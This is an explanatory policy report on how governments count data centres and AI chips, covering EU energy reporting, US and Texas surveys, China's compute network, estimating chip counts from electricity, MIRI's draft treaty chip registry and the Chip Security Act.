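Malaysia wants data centres to disclose their electricity use as well as their chips. The EU has required existing data centres to report their electricity use since 2024, while the US government has stopped one survey, run voluntary pilots and proposed an annual form. China began a national assessment of its underused data centres in 2025. The EU, US and Chinese efforts all needed information about data centres that were already running, as a chip census would, though none was meant to find out who holds AI chips.

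### The EU covers old data centres but doesn't ask about chips

The EU adopted its revised Energy Efficiency Directive on 13 September 2023, according to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the European data centre trade association EUDCA. Article 12 requires data centres to report every year on their energy use and sustainability, with no exemption for those already operating.

The European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 specifies what operators must report to an EU database. It applies to data centres whose installed IT power demand (the power needed by servers, storage and network equipment, excluding cooling) is at least 500 kilowatts (kW). At roughly 1,000 H100s per megawatt (MW), a site could hold almost 500 H100s and stay below the threshold. A university with 200 H100s would have to report only if they were in a data centre whose other equipment brought the total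 to at least 500 kW.

Operators report each data centre's name, owner, operator, location, type and opening date. They also report its installed power, floor area, electricity and water use, waste heat, renewable energy and data traffic. They don't report chip models, quantities or serial numbers.

The closest figure to a measure of computing power is "ICT capacity for servers". Consultants who examined the first round of data for the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) suspected that this measure was too vague to capture GPU servers' performance. A hall full of AI chips and a hall full of email servers could therefore have very similar entries.

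The first reports to the database were due on 15 September 2024 and covered 2023. Later reports are due on 15 May each year. Operators of data centres that serve only defence or civil protection do not have to publish their information, and other operators can withhold trade secrets.

The Commission also let operators leave out their energy and water figures in the first round if they had no system for collecting them in 2023, according to the Uptime Institute, which advises data centres. Colocation companies could estimate their server capacity for the first two rounds, because the servers belong to their tenants.

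### About a third of EU data centres reported

By 20 June 2025, nine months after the deadline, the consultants had data from 770 data centres, or 35% of the 2,199 they estimated were in the EU. The response rate varied widely by country.

| Country | Estimated data centres | Reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
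| Poland | 87 | 36 | 41% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Romania | 59 | 0 | 0% |
| All 27 members | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

The consultants had no usable data from six countries, including Estonia, which had supplied ranges instead of exact figures. Another five countries had only one or two data centres each in the database.

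The 35% figure is uncertain because no member state could give the consultants a full count of the data centres within its borders. The consultants relied mainly on Data Centre Map, a commercial directory that operators join voluntarily. Another directory lists 529 data centres in Germany instead of 456, which would lower the German response rate from 73% to 63%.

Many of the 2,199 may also be too small to have to report. Only 608 of the 770 that reported were definitely above 500 kW, and nobody knows how many of the others are. The consultants concluded that they could not work out how well the scheme had reached the data centres it was meant for, and a chip census could have the same problem.

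Governments were responsible for some of the missing reports. Germany and the Netherlands missed the deadline for submitting their data, and Ireland struggled to set up a collection system. Germany still ended up with the highest response rate of any country. It had passed its own reporting law in November 2023, with a lower threshold of 300 kW.

Some operators also had trouble with bulk uploads, and some had never measured what the Commission wanted to know. Colocation companies, which run most of the EU's data centres, often could not see their tenants' data or had signed contracts that stopped them from sharing it, as in Malaysia.

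### Many of the figures were wrong

The consultants considered 76.8% of the reporting data centres reliable. They compared each operator's figures with one another and with normal ranges for the industry, but did not visit any data centres to verify them.

One of their tests divides a data centre's annual energy use by its installed power, which gives the number of hours it would have to run at full power to use that much energy. This cannot exceed 8,760, the number of hours in a year. Nearly a third of the data centres failed, usually because the result was below 50 hours or above 8,760.

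The EU averages look wrong too. The average site reported 17,075 kW of installed power and used about 19.8 million kWh, equivalent to only 1,160 hours at full power. The German averages give about 4,800 hours, a much more believable figure. Some operators elsewhere most likely entered their power in the wrong unit. The median data centre reported only 1,287 kW, less than a tenth of the average.

These tests catch typing errors well, but they wouldn't catch an operator that reported half its power and half its energy use, because the two figures would still be consistent. The European Commission requires operators to keep records of their meters and measuring points for at least ten years, so an inspector could check the figures later.

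The consultants proposed warning operators about implausible figures as they type them in. This would be especially useful for installed power, the figure that matters most for estimating the number of chips. In the Netherlands, only 39 of the 85 reporting data centres could be confirmed as above the threshold, largely because many had left installed power blank.

### The EU wants to use the data for ratings

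The European Commission (2026) drafted a further regulation that would create an EU labelling scheme for data centres. The draft builds on the data that operators already report, and the database would still not list chips.

The Commission is also considering minimum performance standards. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology industry association, opposes them for now because there is not yet enough reliable data from several rounds of reporting. This objection is reasonable, since two-thirds of data centres were missing from the first round. But if the standards must wait for better data, operators who dislike them can delay them by not reporting. A government planning a chip registry should therefore probably not make later rules depend on a high response rate.

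The EU published an analysis of about a third of its data centres 22 months after adopting the directive. If the world's AI compute doubles every nine months, it grows more than fivefold in that time.

### A lawsuit stopped the first US survey

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistics agency of the Department of Energy, came closer to counting hardware. In early 2024 it used emergency powers to start a mandatory survey of cryptocurrency miners, whose data centres contain many specialised chips. The Uptime Institute describes the survey as covering facility information, electricity use and "a count of installed equipment".

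EIA halted the survey after two mining companies sued and called it rushed and invasive, according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*. EIA had used emergency powers to skip the public comment period that normally comes before a new federal survey. In a settlement on 1 March 2024, about a month after announcing the survey, it agreed to destroy all the answers it had received.

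### EIA then started with volunteers

EIA was much more cautious with ordinary data centres. On 25 March 2026 it launched three pilot studies, with online questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. EIA (2026) had identified 196 companies with data centres in these areas and planned to ask each about at least one site.

Those companies run 1,066 data centres in the three areas, according to a Texas newspaper's figure cited by Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). If every company had answered for one site, the pilots would have covered about 18% of those data centres.

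In a letter published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) on the day the pilots began, Warren and Senator Josh Hawley urged EIA to make data centres report every year. EIA (2026) replied that the type of federal approval it had used allowed only voluntary surveys. It wanted to learn which questions produced good answers before it wrote a mandatory survey.

The questions covered electricity use, on-site power generation, cooling, building size and "server metrics". EIA asked for responses by May and planned to finish a second round in at least three more states by 30 September. It has not said how many companies answered.

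On 27 November 2026 EIA proposed a permanent annual survey, Form EIA-872, for data centres designed for at least 1 MW of IT equipment. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that EIA expects the survey to take 1,400 respondents 12,200 hours a year in total, or less than nine hours each. The comparable figure for the quarterly reports on AI models and clusters that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in 2024 is about 333 hours per company.

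The estimate of 1,400 respondents may be too low if EIA expects one form per site, because the three pilot areas alone have 1,066 data centres, although some of those are presumably smaller than 1 MW. One form could cover several buildings, because the proposal also counts a group of buildings that share power and cooling as a data centre, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026).

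EIA is accepting comments until 26 January 2027 and plans to run the survey later that year. It told the senators in April that it was working towards a mandatory survey, but Voltgrid News found that the November notice did not specify whether companies would have to answer.

Even a complete survey would be of little use to export officials. EIA would publish only totals, and the confidentiality law covering the survey allows the agency to use individual answers only for statistics, so BIS could not use them to find out which companies had room for 10,000 H100s. The promise of confidentiality should help the response rate, but the survey could not also serve as a registry.

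Utilities already know a lot about the largest sites because they bill them for electricity. 商傳媒 reports that US energy regulators recently approved a requirement for utilities to list customers with loads of 50 MW or more on a register. At 1,000 H100s per megawatt, a 50 MW site could hold 50,000 H100s, about the size of cluster that Biden's 2023 order covered.

### Texas got answers from 95% of projects

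Texas moved much faster. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking to connect to the state's main power grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). The audit covered 461 projects, each requesting at least 25 MW, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026). ERCOT published more than 250 questions in September, including some about who owned and controlled each project, and gave developers until 12 October to answer.

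KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95% had responded by 3 December. ERCOT expected to finish the audit a week later and present it on 17 December, about four months after the governor's order.

Abbott had paused approvals for large new data centres until the audit was finished, which gave Texan developers a strong reason to help ERCOT finish it. They are probably no more willing than European developers to answer surveys in general, since many of them had ignored an earlier state survey about water.

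The state had much less leverage over data centres that had already secured electricity. The pause did not apply to sites under construction with an approved grid connection, or to sites that generate their own electricity, according to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026). To put similar pressure on the owners of existing chips, a government would need to control something they still wanted, such as more electricity or new chips.

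Developers were also much more willing to answer in private than to have their answers published. ERCOT had promised to keep individual answers confidential, then asked developers whether it could publish them. Only six projects had agreed by 3 December. ERCOT thought the others might be worried about revealing their exact locations, so it offered to publish only each project's county.

### China wants to put idle computing power to use

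China has a different reason for surveying its data centres. Local governments and companies built large numbers of them in the early 2020s, and many struggled to find customers. In July 2025, press reports citing two people familiar with the matter and an official document described a nationwide assessment of the sector by the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. Some data centres were reportedly using only 20–30% of their capacity.

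China's industry ministry published a plan in May 2025 to connect the country's public computing power through a common network where customers could find and rent it. The plan called for common standards and identifiers by 2026 and nationwide connection by 2028. An identifier here is a label that lets the network recognise a computing resource and send work to it. One identifier can cover a whole cluster, so it need not reveal each chip's serial number.

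A data centre that is three-quarters empty may want to register because doing so might bring in customers, which is a better incentive than most registries can offer. Companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance need most of their own chips, so they have less to gain from listing them. Owners of smuggled Nvidia chips may not want to advertise them. The network could therefore record spare capacity well but miss many of the chips that other governments most want to know about.

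The table compares the timetables of these efforts.

| Effort | Start | First deadline | First usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | Adopted September 2023 | September 2024 | July 2025, about 35% of sites |
| US survey of crypto miners | Early 2024 | February 2024 | None, stopped after a lawsuit |
| US voluntary pilots | March 2026 | May 2026 | None published by late November 2026 |
| US annual survey | Proposed November 2026 | 2027 | After the 2027 survey |
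| Texas audit | August 2026 | October 2026 | Due December 2026 |
| China's plan to connect computing power | May 2025 | 2026, for standards and identifiers | Nationwide connection due by 2028 |

### Estimating chips from electricity

These governments mostly collect electricity data, and it would help if they could use it to work out how many AI chips a data centre has. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse, estimating national electricity use from equipment shipments and the power each device needs.

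Suppose a data centre used 87.6 million kilowatt-hours last year. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average power draw of 10 MW. At 1,000 H100s per megawatt, it has 10,000 H100s.

That estimate assumes that all the electricity goes to H100 servers running at full power all year, with each chip and its share of the server drawing 1 kW. A more careful estimate would be

number of chips = average power at the meter ÷ (cooling overhead × load × full power per chip).

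The cooling overhead is the site's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches the IT equipment, so it also includes losses in power supplies and other building uses. In the EU data it averages 1.21 for data centres above 10 MW and 1.47 for those between 2 and 10 MW. An overhead of 1.21 reduces the estimate to about 8,300 H100s, and an overhead of 1.47 to about 6,800.

The load is the average power of the machines as a share of their full power. The lower the load, the more chips a site must have to use a given amount of electricity. According to The Vanguard USA's *Study* (2026), a Harvard-led team estimated that 403 large US data centres, averaging 40 MW of capacity, used 68–99 terawatt-hours in a year. Running at full capacity all year, they would have used about 141 terawatt-hours, so the estimate implies a load of 48–70%. Some of that capacity may have been empty space,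 in which case the installed machines ran at a higher load.

The number of chips a megawatt can run also depends on the chip model. Nvidia rates the A100 at 400 watts, the H100 at 700 and the B200 at 1,000. If the rest of the server scales in proportion, 1 MW can run about 1,750 A100s, 1,000 H100s or 700 B200s. The table applies different assumptions to the same electricity consumption.

| Chip | Cooling overhead | Load | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
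|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | None | 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H100 | 1.47 | 100% | 6,800 | 6,800 |
| H100 | 1.21 | 58% | 14,200 | 14,200 |
| A100 | 1.47 | 100% | 11,900 | 3,800 |
| A100 | 1.21 | 48% | 30,100 | 9,500 |
| B200 | 1.47 | 100% | 4,800 | 10,800 |
| B200 | 1.21 | 48% | 12,100 | 27,400 |

The number of chips ranges from 4,800 to 30,100, and the computing power from 3,800 to 27,400 H100-equivalents.

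All these estimates assume that the data centre contains only AI servers. The true number could be zero, because a bank or a video service can use 10 MW without owning any AI chips.

Installed IT power, which EU operators already report, is more useful than an electricity bill because it removes the uncertainty about cooling and load. An AI data centre with 10 MW of IT equipment would have about 17,500 A100s, 10,000 H100s or 7,000 B200s. Depending on the model, the number of chips still varies by a factor of 2.5 and the computing power by a factor of almost three, from 5,500 to 15,900 H100-equivalents.

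Electricity data is better for ruling out false declarations. A site with a 1 MW connection can't run 10,000 H100s at full power, whatever its owner declares. If its electricity use suddenly triples, an inspector has a good reason to visit. But these checks work only for sites that appear in the data. The 758 H100s that can trigger the US licence rule of November 2026 need about 0.76 MW, so a data centre built just for them would have to report in the EU but would be too small for the proposed US survey.

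EIA could still add a question to its form about the model and number of AI chips. The answers would remove most of the uncertainty in these estimates.

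## A draft treaty that would register every sizeable cluster in 120 days

The EU database and the planned American survey cover data centres but don't list individual chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, would make governments list individual chips by serial number. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until somebody knows how to do so safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of AI training runs and bans some AI research. The coalition would enforce the training limits by tracking nearly all AI chips.

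A new Coalition Technical Body would run the register. The United States and China would sit on an Executive Council above it, where each could veto its decisions. No government has adopted any of the draft, and MIRI's researchers describe its numbers as their best guesses.

### What counts as a covered cluster

The treaty would apply to every "covered chip cluster", meaning any set of AI chips with a combined capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents (a TPP of 253,440). Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their machines exceeds 25 Gbit/s, or if they work together on a job over any network.

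A standard H100 server holds eight chips, so a laboratory with two servers has exactly 16 and falls outside the definition. A third server in the same building would bring the laboratory under the definition. A single Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack, with 72 newer chips, is far above the threshold.

Being in the same place is enough, so the definition also covers chips that nobody has plugged in. A distributor with 40 boxed H100s in a warehouse has a covered cluster. So does a colocation building where three tenants have eight H100s each, although no tenant has more than 16. The draft puts the duty to register on governments, so each government would have to decide whether the landlord or the tenants report the chips.

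In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* added a second test to make secret training across many small sites harder. A set of chips now also counts if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount on 16 H100s. The H200 is as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes instead of 80, so an owner could keep 16 H200s under the original definition but only nine under the new one.

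The US rule of November 2026 starts at 758 H100s, about 47 times the treaty's threshold, and Biden's 2023 order started at about 50,000. The treaty would cover the university with 200 H100s, which is below both American thresholds.

### Why 16 H100s

The threshold follows from the draft's limits on training. Training runs of more than 10^22 operations would need approval and monitoring, and runs of more than 10^24 would be illegal. The upper limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about three times that many operations to train its V3 model in 2024.

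An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. MIRI assumes that a training run achieves half of that, so 16 chips manage

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second.

Dividing 10^22 by this speed gives about 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. Reaching 10^24 takes a hundred times as long, which is two years.

Someone with the largest cluster the treaty leaves unregistered could therefore exceed the lower limit in about a week. MIRI's researchers accept this because models of that size have so far seemed harmless. To exceed the upper limit, the same person would have to run the cluster for two years without anyone noticing. The university could exceed the upper limit in about two months with its 200 H100s.

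They also chose 16 because very few individuals own that many H100s, so hobbyists would be unlikely to break the treaty by accident.

### What the register would require

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would have to find every covered cluster in its territory, bring it into a declared site, and give the Coalition Technical Body a register of the chips. The register would list the chips' location, type and quantity, how they are connected, and their serial numbers or other identifiers where available. Each government would then have to send an updated register at least every 90 days.

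Anyone moving chips, even within one country, would need approval, and the government would have to give 14 days' notice so that inspectors could watch. Emergency moves could go ahead first, and officials would check them afterwards.

Broken and surplus chips would stay on the register as working chips until officials certified their destruction. Otherwise an owner could write off 500 chips as faulty, repair them and use them somewhere else. Failures alone would create little paperwork. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, the 20 million AI chips shipped by the end of 2025 would need about 90,000 destruction certificates a year. Officials would have far more retired chips to certify, an average of 4 million a year if owners scrapped them after five years.

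Large data centres could mostly stay where they are, with cameras and inspectors added. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move to a monitored site. The university would still own its 200 chips, but it would send them to a large data centre and use them over the internet. For clusters of 1,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents, the outcome seems to depend on whether inspectors can secure the existing building.

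Sets of 16 or fewer chips could stay unregistered where they are, as long as nobody combined them. Governments would have to make "reasonable efforts" to notice people buying chips to build new clusters. MIRI considered registering every chip as powerful as an H100, but did not expect many to remain outside clusters once the clusters were registered.

### 120 days or two years

An appendix to the draft sets out a timetable that starts with the largest clusters, because they could break the training limit within hours.

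| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Registered by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The treaty's main text gives governments 120 days to register all covered clusters, but the appendix gives them two years for clusters of 16 to 100. A government that was exactly on the appendix's schedule would therefore be in breach of the treaty from day 121, which can lead to sanctions under other articles.

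Under the appendix, owners are expected to have reported all covered clusters by day 100, which partly reconciles the two dates. Officials could then spend the rest of the two years looking for unreported clusters. But the main text requires governments to find the clusters themselves, so the drafters would still need to change one of the dates.

The 120 days also have to cover moving the chips. MIRI's researchers accept that this could take longer than finding them, because somebody may first have to build space to house them.

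Even so, the timetable is far shorter than the EU's, which produced data on about a third of data centres after 22 months. It relies on work done before the treaty takes effect. Governments would already be tracking clusters of more than 1,000 H100-equivalents, and inspectors would have trained and prepared the receiving sites. The census lag would be much longer if measured from the start of that work.

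New chips would not add to the count, because inspectors would track them from the factory. Any factory where this was impossible would have to stop making AI chips.

### Most chips turn up before most clusters

Suppose a country has 6,250 covered clusters, in the sizes shown here.

| Size of each cluster | Number of clusters | Total chips | Deadline | Share of clusters registered | Share of chips registered |
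|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 | Day 1 | 0.2% | 39% |
| 20,000 | 40 | 800,000 | Day 1 | 0.8% | 71% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 400,000 | Day 10 | 4% | 86% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 200,000 | Day 100 | 20% | 94% |
| 30 | 5,000 | 150,000 | Year 2 | 100% | 100% |

The shares are running totals. On the first day officials register only 50 clusters, but these contain 71% of the chips. By day 100 they have registered 94% of the chips but have still not found four-fifths of the clusters. Registering the remaining 6% of the chips takes most of the two years.

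These numbers are invented, but MIRI's own projection has the same shape. It assumes cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few very large clusters account for much of the total. MIRI fitted the distribution to the list of AI supercomputers by Pilz and colleagues. That list deliberately leaves out small clusters, so the lower end of the curve is an extrapolation. Nobody knows whether a country like this one would have 5,000 or 50,000 clusters of about 30 chips.

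### What finds a cluster of each size

MIRI rated how much each method would help a government find clusters in its own country. The table leaves out tracking through firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. A dash means MIRI does not count on the method for clusters of that size.

| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory declarations | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
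| Sales records | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Inspections | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Interviews and informants | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Satellites and aircraft | Strong | Strong | Partial | – | – |
| Electricity use | Partial | Partial | – | – | – |
| Paying owners to sell or store chips | – | – | Partial | Strong | Strong |
| Undercover operations | – | – | – | Strong | Strong |
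| Watching the black market | – | – | Partial | Strong | Strong |
| Whistleblowers | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and usually has its own electrical substation and a lot of cooling equipment that satellites can see. A cluster of 100 draws about 100 kW and fits in an ordinary building. To find clusters that small, officials need information from people, such as owners who want compensation, dealers who fall for an undercover buyer, or technicians who remember installing the machines.

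The "strong" rating for declarations at every size seems generous, given how patchy the EU's first round of compulsory reporting was. A treaty would presumably carry harsher penalties, but some owners of 20 chips would still not hear about it.

The ratings change when one country checks another. Electricity monitoring and whistleblowers become strong methods, because foreign inspectors have less access to everything else. Undercover operations are dropped, since no government wants foreign agents running them on its territory.

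Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful that buildings can be found. They think satellites would struggle to tell an AI data centre from another kind, and that a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips. They suggest that searching might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered. MIRI's draft, which Scher co-wrote a year later, gives around 10,000 chips as the size that intelligence services could probably find. Both estimates could be right, because most existing data centres belong to companies that never tried to hide them, while a state building a secret site after the treaty would take more care.

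For this reason Scher and Thiergart prefer to follow the chips, starting with whoever made and sold them.

### Comparing sales records with declarations

Under the draft, officials would collect several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. They would then compare those sales with the declarations for a whole country, as investigators would need to do for Megaspeed.

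| Step | Chips |
|---|---|
| Sold to buyers in the country | 500,000 |
| Bought second-hand from abroad | + 6,000 |
| Resold abroad, with export papers | − 38,000 |
| Returned or scrapped, with papers | − 8,000 |
| **Should still be in the country** | **460,000** |
| Declared in covered clusters | − 431,000 |
| Sold to buyers with 16 or fewer, who need not declare | − 9,000 |
| In transit on the day of the count | − 3,000 |
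| Declared late, after a reminder | − 5,000 |
| **Unexplained** | **12,000** |

The remaining 12,000 chips are only 2.6% of the number that should be there, but they are a serious problem for this treaty. If they were all in one secret data centre, they could perform 10^24 operations in about a day.

Chips that appear in sales records but not in the registry may well not be hidden. Nvidia and a server maker could both have recorded the same chips as sold, so officials counted them twice. Some owners will have thrown chips away in 2024, when nobody required a disposal certificate. At a failure rate of 0.45% a year, about 4,000 of 460,000 chips would fail in two years. A company may have bought servers through its head office and installed them in another country. Some buyers who ordered 20 chips may have sold five to a friend, leaving themselves with too few to declare.

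Serial numbers help officials tell these cases apart. If the missing chips trace back to 3,000 buyers, each short by about four, the likely cause is bad bookkeeping. If 9,000 of them went to one reseller that closed a month after delivery, officials should start with the reseller.

Officials also need serial numbers when the totals agree. If smugglers took 12,000 chips out of the country and brought in 12,000 others, the totals would still match. But 12,000 serial numbers on the sales list would be missing from the declarations, and 12,000 declared chips would not correspond to any local sale.

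*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests checking the locations and owners of random samples of chips, from manufacture to disposal. If officials draw the sample from the sellers' lists instead of the declarations, they can detect undeclared chips. In the example, a random sample of 100 of the 460,000 serial numbers has about a 93% chance of including at least one of the 12,000 missing chips. Inspectors would then have to find out whether that chip was in a secret data centre or had been thrown away.

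Countries would also have to compare their results, because chips smuggled into China through Malaysia or Singapore would show up as a shortfall in the transit country and a surplus in China.

However, Chinese holders of these chips would have a good reason not to declare them, because the Coalition Technical Body would pass everything it received to both the American and Chinese governments. A company in Shenzhen that declared 2,000 smuggled H100s would be giving American prosecutors evidence against its suppliers. The draft suggests paying owners to bring chips forward, but does not include an amnesty.

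### What inspectors would do

Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech version of the scheme. Countries report which data centres house AI chips, count the chips and keep a registry, and inspectors visit to check that a random sample is present. If inspectors visit too rarely to catch chips being removed between visits, they can add cameras and control the exits.

They estimate that governments could set up both the registry and the inspections in less than a year. But they assume political will as strong worldwide as it was in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have low confidence in most of their estimates. They also list tracking existing chips among the jobs governments should start early.

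They suggest that governments might also register data centres that have no AI chips but could house them. If the threshold were 1 MW, this second registry would contain thousands or tens of thousands of buildings. It would give inspectors a list of places to look for missing chips.

Avellar and Grunewald describe what a visit could involve. The company would first send its inventory, a map of the racks, its delivery records and the names of the staff who would meet the inspectors. On site, the inspectors would check serial numbers against the inventory and take photographs stamped with the time and location. The staff names matter because, in the alleged Super Micro scheme, one defendant attended an inspection pretending to be an assistant from a local law firm.

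Serial numbers on stickers are easy to fake, and Scher and Thiergart do not expect them to withstand a determined government. A stronger check is to switch a chip on and verify its identity using a secret key stored inside it. This takes longer, so Avellar and Grunewald would use serial numbers to screen chips and the key to confirm their identity.

The MIRI draft also provides for challenge inspections of suspected undeclared sites, modelled on those in the treaty banning chemical weapons. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Until then, officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. An operator could switch off 5,000 chips in a day but probably couldn't remove them unseen.

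Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year, unless the Executive Council changed the limit. That might be enough to check suspected large sites, but it would be too few to search for thousands of small clusters.

A bigger weakness is that the Executive Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus. At first its only members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Blocking one would leave the building uninspected, though it would look very suspicious, and the treaty would let the other side respond with sanctions or, as a last resort, a military strike.

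### Is the threshold too low?

The EU's AI law sets its threshold for the riskiest models at 10^25 operations, and a Californian law uses 10^26. A cluster of 16 H100s would need about 20 years to perform 10^25 operations and 200 years to perform 10^26. It can therefore seem absurd to make a laboratory with three servers ship them to a government-approved site.

MIRI replies that nobody knows how much computing it takes to train a dangerous model, so the world should leave a wide margin. The amount needed for a given ability has also been falling about threefold a year as researchers find better methods. After three years at that rate, 16 H100s could do what once took 432. The treaty would ban much of the research behind this trend, but MIRI does not assume that a ban would stop it completely. It thinks the threshold might have to fall to eight H100-equivalents.

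The stronger objection is that governments could not enforce the rule. MIRI concedes that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable". A threshold of 100 would be much easier to enforce. In the invented country, officials would have 1,250 clusters to find instead of 6,250, and they would finish on day 100, within the treaty's deadline. But an unregistered cluster could then reach the illegal level in 117 days instead of two years. The better choice depends on how likely officials are to find the small clusters. If they would miss most of them, the threshold of 16 provides much less protection than the two-year figure suggests.

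### Governments that falsify their records

The treaty is meant for two governments that do not trust each other, and either could leave a military data centre off its register. MIRI responds that even a secret government project probably bought its chips through ordinary channels, so the sale would appear in somebody's records.

This works best when the records are held abroad. China cannot alter the records of Nvidia or TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. It has far more influence over Huawei and Chinese factories that make AI chips. Chinese inspectors might likewise wonder whether the US government had asked an American server maker to hide some invoices.

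Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests catching factories that report fewer chips than they make by putting sensors on the production machines and looking for undeclared purchases of materials. Sensors would help only with future chips, so for the existing stock inspectors would have to work from old purchase records, which a government could also have changed.

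The draft therefore relies heavily on spies and whistleblowers. It would cancel confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting hidden chips, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A secret data centre needs builders, electricians and engineers, any of whom could report it. This seems a reasonable way to catch a project with 50,000 chips, but a less convincing way to find a room with 50.

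### Time to hide chips, and the cost of collecting them

MIRI's researchers acknowledge that a staged timetable gives states more opportunity to hide chips. Officials would not concentrate on clusters of under 100 until day 100, so an owner who knew this would have more than three months to split up a larger one. The treaty would forbid this. Staff would also go to the major data centres on the first day to stop chips from leaving, but the owner of 500 chips in an office basement would probably not get such a visit.

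Dropping the stages would not help much, because no government has enough inspectors to visit 6,250 sites on one day. Securing the sales records early would help more, because they would still show a purchase from 2024 even if the owner moved the chips after the treaty took effect. The negotiations would be public long before then, so anyone planning to hide chips would start during them, and a government that waited for the treaty before collecting records would be too late.

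Owners would also want compensation. In the United States, the Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. The draft suggests that governments could buy chips outright, at a lower price for broken ones, or let owners keep them and offer cheap electricity at the monitored sites. Scher and Thiergart propose tax incentives for universities and small companies that move their chips into large data centres.

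In the invented country, clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips contain 350,000 chips in total. Buying them all at $25,000 each would cost $8.75 billion, though used chips should be cheaper. Housing them in data centres instead would avoid most of that cost but would take about 350 MW of capacity, more than xAI's first Colossus site used. Finding that much spare capacity within 120 days would be very hard.

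The draft proposes no payment for the largest potential loss, which is in the value of the chips themselves. A company with 100,000 H100s could keep them in place and go on running existing models, but it could no longer train large new ones, so its chips might be worth far less.

### Who would sign it

MIRI's researchers accept that governments lack the political will to sign this treaty. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that this is true of many policies "right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a crisis or a surge of public support could change governments' minds quickly. That is possible, but the *Summary* does not indicate when it might happen.

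Governments could begin without the treaty. In MIRI's proposed sequence, the United States and China would first track chips at home and publish limited figures. They would then exchange confidential yearly reports on the location and capacity of their data centres, and only after that negotiate limits on training. A government that doubts superintelligence is dangerous could still want the first step, because the records would help it enforce export controls.

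Some countries would probably stay out of the treaty. MIRI argues that it could work without them, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could deter and detect projects elsewhere. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members, so a non-member without its own factories would have to smuggle chips or rely on those it already had. It would have no duty to register its existing chips, so the coalition would have to estimate their number from old sales records and intelligence.

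## Adding location checks to chips already in use

Governments could check declarations much faster if each AI chip could prove roughly where it was. The Chip Security Act, a bill close to passing the US Congress, would require a way to verify that advanced AI chips sent abroad have not ended up in China or another restricted country. It would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of those chips. But the main requirement applies only when somebody exports or transfers a chip, so most chips already running abroad could stay as they are.

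### The bill is close to becoming law

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster co-sponsored a House version, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The original text, the Office of Representative Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification. A House committee approved a later version on 26 March 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

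Its sponsors then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the leaders of both chambers had agreed to this by 3 December 2026, as had Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Congress still has to pass the whole package, as it has every year for half a century.

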